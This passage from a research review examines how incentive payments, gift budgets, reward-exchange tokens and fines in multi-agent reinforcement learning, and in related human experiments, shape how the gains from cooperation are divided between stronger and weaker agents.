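For an equal split, the agent at the door would have to pay the agent at the lever 5.5, but the cap was 2. The best solution takes a single step, so the agent at the lever could receive at most 2 and end with 1 of the 9. With three players, an equal split would require the agent at the door to pay each of the others about 3.67. Payments at the cap of 2 would leave it with 6 and the others with 1 each.

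A reward at the cap of 2 is enough to outweigh the penalty for pulling the lever. A higher cap would have allowed an equal split, but the agent at the door would have had no reason to offer one.

The shares here are lopsided because the game rewards only one role and the payments need only cover the cost of the other. Unequal power isn't the cause, since the agents start out identical and either could have ended up at the door. An unequal outcome in an experiment with unequal agents may have the same cause. To show that greater resources produced it, an experimenter would have to compare it with the outcome between equal agents.

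### Cleaning and harvesting

In Cleanup, a larger game, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, but apples stop growing as waste builds up in a river. An agent has to be in the river, away from the apples, to clear the waste, so each agent gets more reward if another does the cleaning.

Yang and colleagues trained pairs of LIO agents on a small and a larger map, with five runs on each. One agent cleaned the river and received payments, while the other paid it and collected almost all the apples. The pairs gathered far more apples than ordinary learners, which cleaned the river and then competed for the harvest. They came close to the result of a single controller trained to maximize the joint reward.

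To find out what the harvester was rewarding, Yang and colleagues periodically replaced its partner with scripted agents. One moved in the river without cleaning, one cleaned successfully, and one fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste. At several points up to episode 35,000, the harvester rewarded successful cleaning much more than a miss. After 40,000 episodes, it rewarded misses too. By then its real partner almost always cleaned successfully, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the harvester may have "forgotten" the difference. Rewards for the wrong action can also set the pair back. In one run, the cleaner stopped cleaning for a while around episode 30,000.

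The agents' starting positions may decide which one cleans. Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, tested LIO on the small map with one agent starting in the river and the other near the apples. The agent in the river became the cleaner. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced LIO with an equal split of all rewards, so the division of work doesn't depend on one agent having power over the other. The cleaner's income under LIO does depend on what the harvester chooses to pay, whereas both agents profited from each apple under the equal split.

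LIO was less successful with three agents. Kölle and colleagues found that the agents had no clear strategy for who would clean. When the agents could instead trade shares in one another's rewards, one of them learned to clean.

### What the payments cost the giver

In all these experiments, Yang and colleagues charge the cost of payments only to the incentive function, because it alone determines the payments. The policy that collects the apples or goes through the door never bears that cost. How much a payment counts depends on the cost coefficient α, which they set differently in each game.

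| Game | Payment cap | Cost coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 |
| Escape Room | 2 | 1, with a separate and slower update |
| Cleanup | 2 | 0.0001 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, paying cost the giver nothing, because it created the rewards rather than giving up its own, so it had no reason to limit them. In Cleanup, paying cost almost nothing. An agent that paid the cap of 2 at each of the 50 steps in an episode would lower its objective by about 0.01, or a hundredth of an apple. An agent that had to hand over its own apples would have much more reason to limit what it paid.

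Escape Room was the only environment where a payment of 1 counted as a full loss of 1 for the giver. Even there, the researchers applied the cost through a separate update with a learning rate of 0.0001, compared with 0.001 for the benefits. They kept the cost small because when α, the weight on the cost, is too large, the giver cuts its payments to zero before the recipient can respond, and neither learns what payments can do. They note that when α is zero, the giver may make large payments for no purpose.

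We therefore can't infer from the Prisoner's Dilemma and Cleanup results what a giver with a limited budget would do, and the joint rewards for those games don't show which agent did better. In Cleanup, the payments could in principle add up to 100 over an episode, so a cleaner that collected no apples might still have received substantial reward. Asymmetric Escape Room provides better evidence of a recipient losing out, because Yang and colleagues plot the recipient's reward separately and because paying had a real cost.

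### Misuse of the payment channel

LIO agents accept whatever rewards others send. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others.

Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *PIMbot*, using simulated robots that used LIO in Escape Room and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They found that a dishonest robot could manipulate the payments to raise its own reward or to make the group's task fail, since recipients don't check whether a payment is deserved. In one test, a robot that kept paying others but ignored the payments it received consistently earned more from the environment than its partners did.

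That robot had the same means as the others, but it made influence one-way by making itself impossible to influence. This didn't always hurt the group. Nikkhoo and colleagues found that in two-player Escape Room, the robots reached the best joint result after about 12,500 episodes, compared with 20,000 for standard LIO. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best joint result requires both robots to cooperate, the same behaviour benefited only the robot that used it.

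### Later experiments on who gains

Much of the later research still focuses more on whether agents cooperate than on how they divide the gain. Demir and colleagues observe that most studies of social dilemmas assume that all agents have the same available actions and payoffs.

In their 2026 experiments, for example, Altmann and colleagues retested LIO alongside their own method, DRIVE, in four games with two to twelve agents. LIO agents cooperated well in the Prisoner's Dilemma with its original payoffs, but not when the researchers rescaled them. The researchers mainly measured how often agents cooperated, whose coins they collected and how long a shared supply of apples lasted. All the agents in a test used the same method, so none had a built-in advantage in paying or predicting.

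DRIVE addresses the lopsided result that LIO produced in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its agents compare rewards and exchange the difference. If one prisoner defects and gets 0 while the other repeatedly cooperates and gets −3, the exchange swaps the two rewards, so the defector gets −3 and has no reason to keep defecting. But the agents have to report their rewards truthfully, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false reports could lead to unjustified penalties.

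*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports individual results for unequal agents in a five-agent version of Cleanup, where two agents value each apple twice as much as the others do. All five ate about the same number of apples, so those two each ended with about twice the return of the others. The agents had built-in concern for one another and made no payments, so the experiment shows how unequal tastes affect returns, but not how unequal paying power does.

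*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) comes closer to one-sided payment. In its model, a single payer collects everything two workers produce and offers each the same share of their own output. The workers differ in skill, which the payer can't see. Working has a fixed cost, and either worker can reject the offer. All three learn at the same time.

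They compared a payer rewarded only for its own income with two alternatives. One always gave the workers two thirds of what they produced. The other learned what to offer but lost reward when the three parties' wealth was unequal. The figures below are averages over five runs. Equality is 1 when all three parties end with the same wealth.

| Game and payer | Total wealth | Equality | Poorest party |
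|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game, self-interested | 3.4 | 0.200 | −0.2 |
| Coin Game, fixed two-thirds share | 45.5 | 0.947 | 11.2 |
| Coin Game, penalized for inequality | 45.5 | 0.992 | 14.7 |
| Gather-Trade-Build, self-interested | 134.5 | 0.854 | 17.7 |
| Gather-Trade-Build, fixed two-thirds share | 180.7 | 0.917 | 38.3 |
| Gather-Trade-Build, penalized for inequality | 306.4 | 0.913 | 75.5 |

In the Coin Game, where the workers move around a grid collecting coins, the self-interested payer earned far less than it did under the fixed share. The total was 3.4 and the poorest party ended at −0.2, so the payer can't have ended with more than 3.8. Under the fixed share, its third of everything produced came to at least 15. Tłuczek and colleagues explain that such a payer tends towards offers that barely cover the workers' costs, which gives the workers little reason to explore and improve. They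 also had to make the payer learn much more slowly than the workers. Otherwise it would have cut its offers to nothing before the workers learned to reject bad ones, and production would have collapsed.

The self-interested payer did less damage in Gather-Trade-Build, a more complex game in which workers gather materials, trade them and build houses. Total wealth was about a quarter lower than under the fixed share, and the poorest party had less than half as much. The reported figures don't show whether the payer gained or lost. The high total in the table's last row varied widely between runs, and with heavier penalties for inequality it fell to between 152 and 174, below the total under the fixed share.

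These workers could protect themselves by refusing, which LIO's recipients could not do. Every point their payer gave them also came out of its own income.

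## Where an agent's budget comes from

The payer in Tłuczek and colleagues' experiments could offer workers only a share of what they produced, while LIO agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma could create rewards without giving up any of their own. Rules like these determine how much an agent can give and whether a richer agent can give more than a poorer one.

### Three rules for giving

Lupu and Precup compared three rules. Under all of them, giving is one of the actions an agent can choose at each step, and every gift has the same value.

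Under the zero-sum rule, each gift comes out of the giver's own reward. An agent can give as often as it likes, even if this takes its total reward below zero. Under the other two rules, gifts are new reward, and the giver loses none of its own. The fixed-budget rule gives every agent the same allowance at the start of each episode. The agent can only give this allowance away, and it has to stop once the allowance runs out. Lupu and Precup liken this to the incentives a government might give companies to switch to green technology. Under the replenishable-budget rule, an agent starts each episode with no allowance and earns one by collecting rewards from the environment.

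| Rule | Limit on giving | Cost to the giver | Can a richer agent give more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | None | The full gift | No |
| Fixed budget | Same allowance for all | None | No |
| Replenishable budget | A share of the rewards collected | None | Yes |

Only the replenishable budget ties influence to wealth, and Lupu and Precup suggest that it could model people who become more influential as their possessions grow. The zero-sum rule doesn't favour richer agents, because an agent can give away reward it doesn't have. A version that stopped agents from going below zero would give richer agents an advantage.

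Gifts an agent receives don't add to its replenishable budget. Lupu and Precup excluded them to prevent feedback loops. If each unit received added half a unit to the recipient's budget, two agents passing a gift back and forth could turn one unit of budget into 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units of reward without collecting anything.

### The Harvest experiment

Lupu and Precup tested the rules in Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples on a shared map for 1,000 steps. Each apple is worth 1. How fast apples grow back depends on how many are left nearby, and an area with none left stays empty for the rest of the episode. Agents can also tag one another with a beam, which removes the tagged agent for 25 steps.

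A gift was worth 1 and was split equally among all the other agents in range. The fixed budget was 40 per episode. The replenishable budget grew by 1 for every two apples an agent collected, so the agent needed 80 apples to match the fixed budget.

Without gifts, the agents overharvested from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500 and earned very little. They recovered by tagging one another more, which left fewer agents collecting apples at any time. Agents with either kind of budget went through the same collapse, and only the zero-sum agents avoided it. Their performance dipped briefly, then peaked around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

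Equality ended at about the same level under every rule as it did without gifts. Lupu and Precup measured it as 1 minus the Gini index, so a score of 1 means that all agents earn the same. Among zero-sum agents, equality was very low early in training, when they gave away more than they collected, but it rose as they gave less. Lupu and Precup didn't expect perfect equality, since a good starting position can give an agent a large advantage.

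All ten agents in a run had the same rule, gift size and starting budget, so the experiment didn't test unequal budgets. Replenishable budgets could become unequal during an episode, but the agents couldn't tell one another apart or choose one recipient when several were in range. By the end of training, agents under every rule had almost stopped giving, so a larger budget would have given an agent little influence.

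Even the zero-sum agents' success came largely from a side effect of the gifting rule. Agents sometimes act at random during training, so they sometimes give by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, an agent that gives by accident loses 1 if another agent is in range and nothing otherwise. Lupu and Precup think that these agents learned to tag others early on to avoid that loss. By the time apples became scarce, they could already aim well. For most of the period when the others were overharvesting, the zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents that could not give, yet kept more agents out of the game.

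Lupu and Precup also found signs that gifts encouraged restraint. When they switched off both tagging and giving, zero-sum agents from episodes 1,500 to 3,000 still harvested more sustainably than the others, though they too eventually became greedy.

### Why costly gifts disappear

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) prove in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that no equilibrium of a game played once includes a zero-sum gift. Whatever the other agents do, an agent that gives 10 ends up with 10 less than if it had made the same move and given nothing. Gifts can survive in repeated games, because an agent can make its later moves depend on receiving one.

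Gifts may still affect which equilibrium the agents reach before they stop giving. Wang and colleagues tested this in Stag Hunt, where two agents get 2 each if both hunt, foraging always earns 1, and hunting alone brings a loss. They trained agents 1,024 times in each version, with gifts of 10.

| Loss from hunting alone | Both hunt, without gifts | Both hunt, with gifts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
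| 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Wang and colleagues also found that the gift had to be larger when hunting alone was riskier, so an agent limited to small gifts might have less influence in risky games. They explain the benefit by saying that a gift reduces the recipient's risk. But in a single round, the giver can't make its gift depend on what the recipient does, so the recipient gets the extra 10 whether it hunts or forages and has no new reason to hunt. The benefit may instead come from how the reward lost by giving affects the giver's own learning, much as it did in Harvest.

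Equal budgets don't guarantee equal outcomes either. In *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested zero-sum gifts and fixed budgets in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using agents that learn with simulated quantum circuits. With a fixed budget, each agent could give away 10 units over 50 rounds. The agents cooperated only briefly, and the gap between their rewards was large early in training, which Kölle and colleagues take as a sign that one was exploiting the other. With zero-sum gifts, the agents soon stopped giving and ended up defecting.

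### When an early lead lasts

A replenishable budget can create a feedback loop. An agent that collects more can give more, and if its gifts lead others to help it, it collects more again. A small calculation shows when this loop makes an early lead permanent.

Suppose an episode has several stages, and two agents spend in each stage the budget they earned in the one before. Each collects 20 apples by its own work, plus k extra apples for every unit it spends on influencing others. With half a unit of budget per apple, as in Harvest,

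next budget = ½ × (20 + k × current budget).

The 20 apples are the same for both agents, so each stage multiplies the gap between their budgets by k/2. The table starts with budgets of 20 and 10, a gap of 10.

| Extra apples per unit spent (k) | After one stage | After two | After three | Gap after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 and 15 | 20 and 17.5 | 20 and 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 30 and 20 | 40 and 30 | 50 and 40 | 10 |
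| 3 | 40 and 25 | 70 and 47.5 | 115 and 81.25 | 33.75 |

The early lead fades if a unit of spending brings in fewer than two apples, lasts if it brings in exactly two, and grows if it brings in more. Even when the lead grows, the poorer agent also gains, and for k = 3 the ratio between the budgets falls from 2 to about 1.4 after three stages.

The poorer agent does much worse if the richer one's extra apples come out of the poorer one's share. Suppose every unit an agent spends moves 1.5 apples from its rival to itself. Together the two always collect 40 apples and have a budget of 20. Each unit now affects both agents' harvests, so the gap between their budgets grows by half at every stage. If they start with budgets of 11 and 9, the poorer agent has nothing left after six stages.

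Several things can stop this process. In Lupu and Precup's version, budgets return to zero at the start of each episode, so a lead can carry over only through what the agents have learned. Agents are also limited to giving one unit per step, so any budget beyond the number of remaining steps goes unused. More generally, k is likely to fall as a budget grows, since an agent gains nothing by rewarding a recipient more than is needed to make it cooperate.

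### Learners with unequal wealth

In *Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks*, Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2021) gave learning agents unequal wealth, although these agents paid into a common pool instead of paying one another. In a population of 200 agents, the richest 20 per cent held half the wealth. Each rich agent had 2.5 times the average wealth, and each poor agent had 0.625 times the average.

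In each game, six randomly chosen agents each decided whether to put 10 per cent of their wealth into the pool. The group needed to collect 0.3. If it fell short, there was a 30 per cent chance that each agent would lose 70 per cent of what it had left. Two rich agents could reach the target alone, whereas a group with only poor agents needed five of its six members to contribute.

Merhej and colleagues found that fewer groups reached the target when wealth was unequal than when it was equal. Part of this gap appears even when all agents contribute equally often. If every agent contributes 62 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of groups succeed when wealth is equal, but only 63 per cent when it is unequal. In the unequal population, about a quarter of the groups had no rich members. With poor agents contributing 41 per cent of the time, only 4.5 per cent of those groups succeeded.

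Unequal wealth also affected what the agents learned. A poor agent's contribution covered only about a fifth of the target, so it seldom changed the outcome, and Merhej and colleagues argue that this made it harder for poor agents to learn the purpose of contributing. When disaster was more likely, rich agents contributed noticeably more, while poor agents hardly changed their contributions. A giver with a small budget may have the same problem, because it will rarely see its payments make a difference.

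The rich agents contributed 60 to 80 per cent of the time and the poor agents 40 to 50 per cent, so the rich didn't exploit the poor. Merhej and colleagues also calculated the best equilibrium in which all agents of the same class behave alike. In that equilibrium, rich agents always contributed and poor agents did so at most 40 per cent of the time. The learners were less successful than the agents in this equilibrium and put more of the burden on the poor.

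### Tokens of a fixed size

Some methods have no budgets and let every agent send incentives of the same fixed size. In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), for example, agents exchange tokens that add to or subtract from one another's rewards. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends each neighbour a token worth x. The neighbour sends back x if it is also doing well, counting the token, and −x otherwise. Sending a token doesn't reduce the sender's reward, so MATE creates new rewards rather than transferring them between agents.

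To find out how large x must be, let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting on a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, these are −1, −2, 0 and −3. Altmann and colleagues work out that, with tokens, two cooperators get R + 2x each. If only one agent cooperates, it gets S + x and the defector gets T − x. Mutual defection still gives P.

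Cooperating with a cooperator is therefore at least as good as defecting if R + 2x ≥ T − x, or x ≥ (T − R)/3. Cooperating with a defector is at least as good if S + x ≥ P, or x ≥ P − S. For both to hold, x must be at least the larger of P − S and (T − R)/3. For the two prisoners these are 1 and 1/3, so the token must be worth at least 1. If it is worth between 1/3 and 1, neither agent gains by switching alone, whether both are cooperating or both are defecting.

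MATE gives both agents the same token. If the tokens differed, each agent's choice would depend on the token it receives from the other. Suppose agent B's token is worth 1.1 and agent A's is smaller, and both send tokens under the same conditions as before. Then A always does best by cooperating. The table shows what B does and what each agent gets, including tokens.

| A's token | B's best choice | A gets | B gets |
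|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Cooperate | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | Cooperate | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Defect | −1.9 | −0.2 |

When A's token is 0.5, A gets more than B because it receives larger tokens than it sends. A smaller token does A no harm until it falls below 1/3, because A can then no longer make cooperation worthwhile for B. At 0.2, for example, B defects while A keeps cooperating.

MEDIATE, an extension of MATE, lets agents work out a token's value as they learn and then agree on a common value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Kölle and colleagues, both agents cooperated in over 87 per cent of rounds with the better version of MATE, which used tokens of 1, and in 73 to 83 per cent with MEDIATE, where the tokens settled at around 0.7. A variant that skipped the agreement step also worked well, but its agents all started with the same token value and adjusted it by the same rule.

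### Incentives that adjust to the payoffs

A token of 1 is enough for the original prison terms, but not if every term becomes ten times as long, because defecting on a defector then saves 10 years instead of 1. Altmann and colleagues argue that the same problem affects methods that learn their incentives, such as LIO, because those incentives also have an upper limit. Rescaling an agent's total rewards, as many learning algorithms do, doesn't help because the incentive stays just as small relative to the other rewards.

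Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, has no budget, cap or fixed token. Its agents exchange reward differences in four steps:

1. Each agent compares its reward u with what it expected by calculating u + γV(next) − V(now), where V is its estimate of future reward from a given situation.
2. If the result is zero or more, the agent sends u to its neighbours as a request.
3. Each neighbour subtracts u from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference.
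4. The requesting agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. A responding agent subtracts the lowest difference it has sent from its own.

These steps make a defector and the cooperator it exploits swap rewards. The defector sends its reward of 0 and receives −3 − 0 = −3. If all payoffs become ten times as large, so does the penalty.

In a larger group, the worst-off neighbour sets the penalty, so having little reward doesn't weaken an agent's influence. The incentives are also no longer pure transfers. If one defector with a reward of 0 exploits two agents with −3 each, the incentives lower the defector to −3 and raise both of the others to 0. The three agents' combined reward therefore rises from −6 to −3.

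Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with LIO and MATE while changing the scale of the rewards during training. They ran each test 20 times over 4,000 training rounds. In one test, the rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, and in another they shrank to about 2 per cent of it. In a third, they started at 10 times their original size and rose further in steps. In the last, they swung up and down and repeatedly came close to zero.

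The first three changes had no significant effect on DRIVE. Under the last change, cooperation dipped whenever the payoffs became almost equal, then recovered. LIO still cooperated in a four-agent coin-collecting game, but much less in the other games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. MATE did worse in almost every test, sometimes worse than agents without any incentives. But when the rewards didn't change, MATE was about as good as DRIVE, and slightly better in Harvest.

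LIO's cap on incentive payments may explain some of its failures. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Altmann and colleagues set the cap at 3. When rewards grew steadily, the gain from defecting reached 3 halfway through training, and after that no permitted payment could outweigh it. When rewards were 10 times as large from the start, the gain was already 10. The cap can't explain the failure when rewards shrank, since a payment of 3 was then more than enough. Altmann and colleagues suggest that incentives can also become too strong, and that LIO needs time to learn new ones.

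### When agents' rewards are on different scales

The proof that DRIVE adapts to changes in rewards assumes that each reward r becomes cr + b, with the same positive c and the same b for every agent. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only groups of similar agents.

Demir and colleagues' example of two prisoners shows what can go wrong when this isn't the case. One has the usual payoffs, while the other serves five more years in every outcome. If both cooperate, the first gets −1 and the second −6. Neither has exploited the other, but DRIVE still responds to the difference of 5.

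If only the first prisoner sends a request, the two swap rewards, so the first gets −6 and the second −1. Both still do best by cooperating. If both send requests, the difference between their rewards is transferred twice, and the first gets −11 while the second gets 4. If the first then defects and only the defector sends a request, as Altmann and colleagues assume for one-sided defection, the first gets −8. That is better than −11, so mutual cooperation is no longer stable. DRIVE cannot distinguish a neighbour who is worse off because of exploitation from one who is worse off for some other reason.

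An agent can also escape the penalty by sending no request. A defector that does this receives no difference in return, so it keeps its 0 and leaves the cooperator with −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that this is a poor strategy overall, because the agent gives up the benefits of the exchange, but they concede that DRIVE can't punish an agent that always defects and never sends a request.

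## Unequal power to penalize

A defector can escape DRIVE's penalty by sending no request, but it can't escape an ordinary fine this way, because the punisher can impose the fine alone. Unequal power to fine can therefore hurt the weaker side more than unequal power to pay. A punisher only has to make defecting worse and doesn't have to make cooperating more attractive, which a payer has to do.

### Fines and payments in the Prisoner's Dilemma

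Suppose one prisoner can fine the other, who can't fine back. The punisher threatens a fine of more than 1 for defecting, and then defects itself. The other prisoner gets −3 if it cooperates and −2 minus the fine if it defects, so it cooperates and ends up 1 below its original fallback of −2. The punisher gets 0 and never pays the fee.

The table compares this threat with the smallest payment that works and shows what happens if the threat fails. The figures are calculated from a fine of 1.1 and a fee of 1.

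| Arrangement | Punisher or payer | Other prisoner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Payment of just over 1 | about −1 | about −2 | −3 |
| Threat of a fine, which works | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Threat of a fine, which fails | −3 | −3.1 | −6.1 |

The payment and the successful threat lead to the same choices and the same total payoff, but the threat leaves the punisher better off by 1 and the other prisoner worse off by 1. If both prisoners could make the threat, both would cooperate and get −1 each.

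A larger payment costs the payer more, but a larger threat costs the punisher no more as long as it works. A punisher that can fine the other prisoner 10 could demand anything that would cost that prisoner less than 10.

A naive learner responds to fines, as it does to payments, only after receiving them, so the punisher has to pay some fees first. If the learner cooperates with probability q, the punisher's average cost per round is (1 − q) × fee. With a fee of 1, this cost falls from 0.5 when q is 0.5 to 0.05 when q is 0.95, so the punisher spends most of its budget early on. A payer that gives 1.5 for each act of cooperation spends more as its payments succeed, and its average cost would rise from 0.75 to about 1.43 over the same range.

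### When threats fail

A threat in a single round, like a promised payment, isn't credible unless something binds the punisher to carry it out. Over many rounds, it can be worth paying a fee of 1 to punish, because the other prisoner's cooperation is worth 2 to the punisher each time.

The punisher must also be able to see what the other prisoner did. Suppose it fines a proportion v of defections and, by mistake, a proportion e of cooperative acts. Cooperating is then the better choice only if (v − e) × fine exceeds 1. If v is 0.8 and e is 0.3, the fine must exceed 2. A prisoner that always cooperates would still lose an average of more than 0.6 per round to mistaken fines, and the punisher would keep paying fees.

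Finally, the other prisoner must be unable to leave. If it could leave and get −2, it wouldn't accept −3. To keep it in the game, the punisher would have to cooperate in at least half of the rounds, since the other prisoner gets −1 in those rounds and −3 in the rest.

### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, by Tang, Kong and colleagues, presents APC, a method learning agents use to decide whom to fine and how much.

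1. Each agent trains a neural network to predict which actions by another agent would most reduce its own reward. The network assigns a probability to every action the other agent could take, and a higher probability means greater harm. Once trained, the network stays fixed.
2. An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. With four possible actions, the threshold is 0.25.
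3. The most harmful action carries the full fine, δ. Other defections carry a fraction w of it, in proportion to their probabilities.
4. The agent fines every defection at first. It then lowers its probability of fining by the share of past periods in which fines failed to reduce defection. If they failed in three periods out of four, it fines a quarter of later defections.
5. Each fine costs the penalized agent wδ and the punisher wc, where c is the full fee.

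In a test that allowed partial contributions to a public good, the agents imposed the full fine for contributing nothing, 79 per cent of it for a small contribution, 70 per cent for a slightly larger one, and no fine for a full contribution.

APC defines defection by the harm to the punisher, which need not match the harm to the group. The definition makes no exception for cases where the punisher also defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defection lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 whether or not the punisher cooperates, so by these rules an APC agent that always defects would still fine its partner for defecting.

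### How large the fines must be

Tang and colleagues calculate when APC agents will contribute in a repeated public goods game. Each of five agents has an endowment of 1 and can put it into a pool, which the game multiplies by 3 and divides equally. A contribution returns 3/5 = 0.6 to the agent that made it, so contributing costs that agent 0.4. If each of the other four fines a non-contributor δ, contributing pays when

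0.6 − 1 + 4δ > 0, or δ > 0.1.

The fines on a non-contributor must therefore total more than 0.4. The fee doesn't appear in this condition because an agent's own contribution doesn't affect what it spends on fining others.

In simulations, the agents needed larger fines than this. When each could fine at least 0.3, all of them contributed at every fee tested, from 0 to 1.4. With fines of 0.2, they all contributed only if the fee was 0.4 or less. Tang and colleagues explain that a small fine deters too little, while a high fee makes cooperation harder to learn.

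APC was also tested in four larger games with two to twelve agents. In one of these, Foraging, only some agents could pick a forbidden berry worth 4, and picking it permanently reduced the value of the common berries from 3 to 1. The APC agents learned to prevent this. Of the eight methods tested, only APC did well in all four games. Its success depended heavily on recognizing defection. When the trained network for this was replaced with an untrained one, the joint reward in Foraging fell from 439 to 61.

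However, these joint rewards exclude fines and fees, so they don't measure the group's net gain. Tang and colleagues also gave all agents in each game the same maximum fine, and set the fee equal to it. No agent had more power to punish than the others, even in Foraging, where the agents had different abilities.

The tests show how an agent can outlast an APC punisher. Against a partner programmed to always defect, the APC agent fined often at first and then less and less. This saves the punisher fees, but an agent that can bear the early fines, or can't learn from them, eventually escapes most later ones.

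### One strong punisher among five

The condition for contributing also shows what could happen if the five agents had unequal power to fine. In a hypothetical case that Tang and colleagues did not test, one agent can fine 0.5 and the other four can fine only 0.05 each.

A weak agent would be fined 0.5 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.65 for contributing nothing. This is more than the 0.4 it would lose by contributing, so it contributes. The strong agent would be fined only 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, so it doesn't. The weak agents' four contributions of 1 become 12 in the pool, and each agent, including the strong one, receives 2.4.

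| Power to fine | Strong agent gains | Each other agent gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little to make anyone contribute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One can fine 0.5, four can fine 0.05 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 8 |
| All five can fine 0.14 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The table assumes that the weak agents stop fining the strong one once they see that the fines have no effect, as APC agents would. If they continued, the strong agent would get 2.2 and the weak agents would pay fees.

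Compared with no enforcement, the strong agent makes everyone better off. Each weak agent gains 1.4, and the strong agent's larger gain might be seen as its reward for keeping order. But in the last row, the same total fining power, 0.7, is divided equally. Every agent then faces fines of 0.56 for not contributing, so all contribute. Compared with this equal division, concentrating the power leaves each weak agent 0.6 worse off and the group as a whole 2 worse off. Whether the strong agent is a benefactor or an exploiter therefore depends on whether the group could realistically have shared the power.

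The weak agents also gain only because the strong agent demands nothing beyond contributions. It could also demand a tribute from each of them and fine any agent that withholds either the contribution or the tribute. A weak agent that refuses both saves 0.4 plus the tribute but loses 0.65, so the strong agent can demand just under 0.25. Each weak agent then keeps about 1.15. If the strong agent could fine 2 instead of 0.5, it could demand almost 1.75, leaving each weak agent with about −0.35, which is worse than what it would get with no enforcement.

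### Strong punishers in groups of people

Experiments with people give more favourable results. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, studied a public goods game played in groups of four. Every player paid the same fee for each punishment point, but a point from one player, the strong one, took more from its target than a point from any of the other three.

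Nikiforakis and his co-authors saw reasons to expect either result. A strong player might enforce cooperation alone, so the others would not have to decide who should punish. But a strong player would have less to fear from the others, so it might contribute less, and other players might follow its example. The group would also depend on one person's willingness to punish.

In the experiment, groups with unequal punishing power cooperated as much as equal groups with the same average power, and were just as efficient. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak ones and punished more, but still earned more, probably because they lost less to other players' fines. An earlier working paper on the same experiment had reported that strong players contributed less, so the evidence that they don't free-ride is less secure than the evidence that they punish more.

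How a strong player gets its power also matters. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), 350 students played in groups of five for 20 rounds. Each round, players could contribute up to 20 units to a project that paid every player 0.3 units per unit contributed. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 unit and initially took 1 unit from its target. In 27 groups, players could transfer some or all of their punishing power to others. A player who received one other member's full power could take 2 units per point.

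These groups maintained and even slightly increased their contributions. Contributions fell in 16 groups with fixed, equal power and in another 27 groups where the researchers imposed the same changes in power that the first 27 had chosen.

Players tended to voluntarily give power to people who contributed and who punished free riders. Contributions rose when power became more concentrated, before the newly powerful player had used that power, as one would expect if the threat itself had an effect. Cooperation increased in 17 of the 27 groups and declined in the other 10, which more often failed to give the most power to someone who reliably punished free riders.

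The powerful players in this experiment earned less than their group's average, because they paid for punishment that benefited everyone. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, likewise found that groups tacitly leave punishment to their strongest member, even when that member loses money by punishing. The strong agent in the five-agent example is in the opposite position. However, Gross and colleagues gave powerful players no way to take a larger share of the project, and the researchers acknowledge that power brings such benefits in most societies.

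### When only one person can fine

Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2012), in *Hierarchy, Coercion, and Exploitation*, gave one player in each pair a clear opportunity to use fines for personal gain. A senior worker suggested how much effort, from 0 to 10, a junior worker should make. The junior then chose an effort level e, which gave the senior 12 + 2e and the junior 24 − 2e. Effort only transferred money from the junior to the senior, and an effort of 3 gave each of them 18. The senior could then fine the junior any amount up to the junior's full earnings, paying 0.2 for each unit of the fine.

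If both players cared only about money and the junior believed the threat, the senior could demand an effort of 10. The junior would still earn 4, which is better than losing everything. Actual effort over ten rounds was far lower on average.

| Average per round | Junior knows the senior's earnings | Junior doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| Effort suggested | 4.66 | 6.35 |
| Effort made | 3.03 | 3.64 |
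| Senior's earnings before fees | 18.05 | 19.28 |
| Junior's earnings before fines | 17.95 | 16.72 |
| Junior's earnings after fines | 15.46 | 12.41 |

Seniors asked for more than an equal split in both versions, but they got slightly more only when juniors couldn't see what seniors earned. Fines didn't increase effort in the following round, and when juniors couldn't see seniors' earnings, effort fell slightly after fines.

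This resistance limits how far the prison arithmetic applies to people. The juniors gave up money rather than accept a clearly unfair demand. A learner that maximizes only its own reward has no such motive, so a punisher might meet much more resistance from people than from such learners. Even when their resistance prevented exploitation, the juniors lost about 2.5 units per round to fines, while the seniors paid only about 0.5 in fees.

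### Retaliation and leaving

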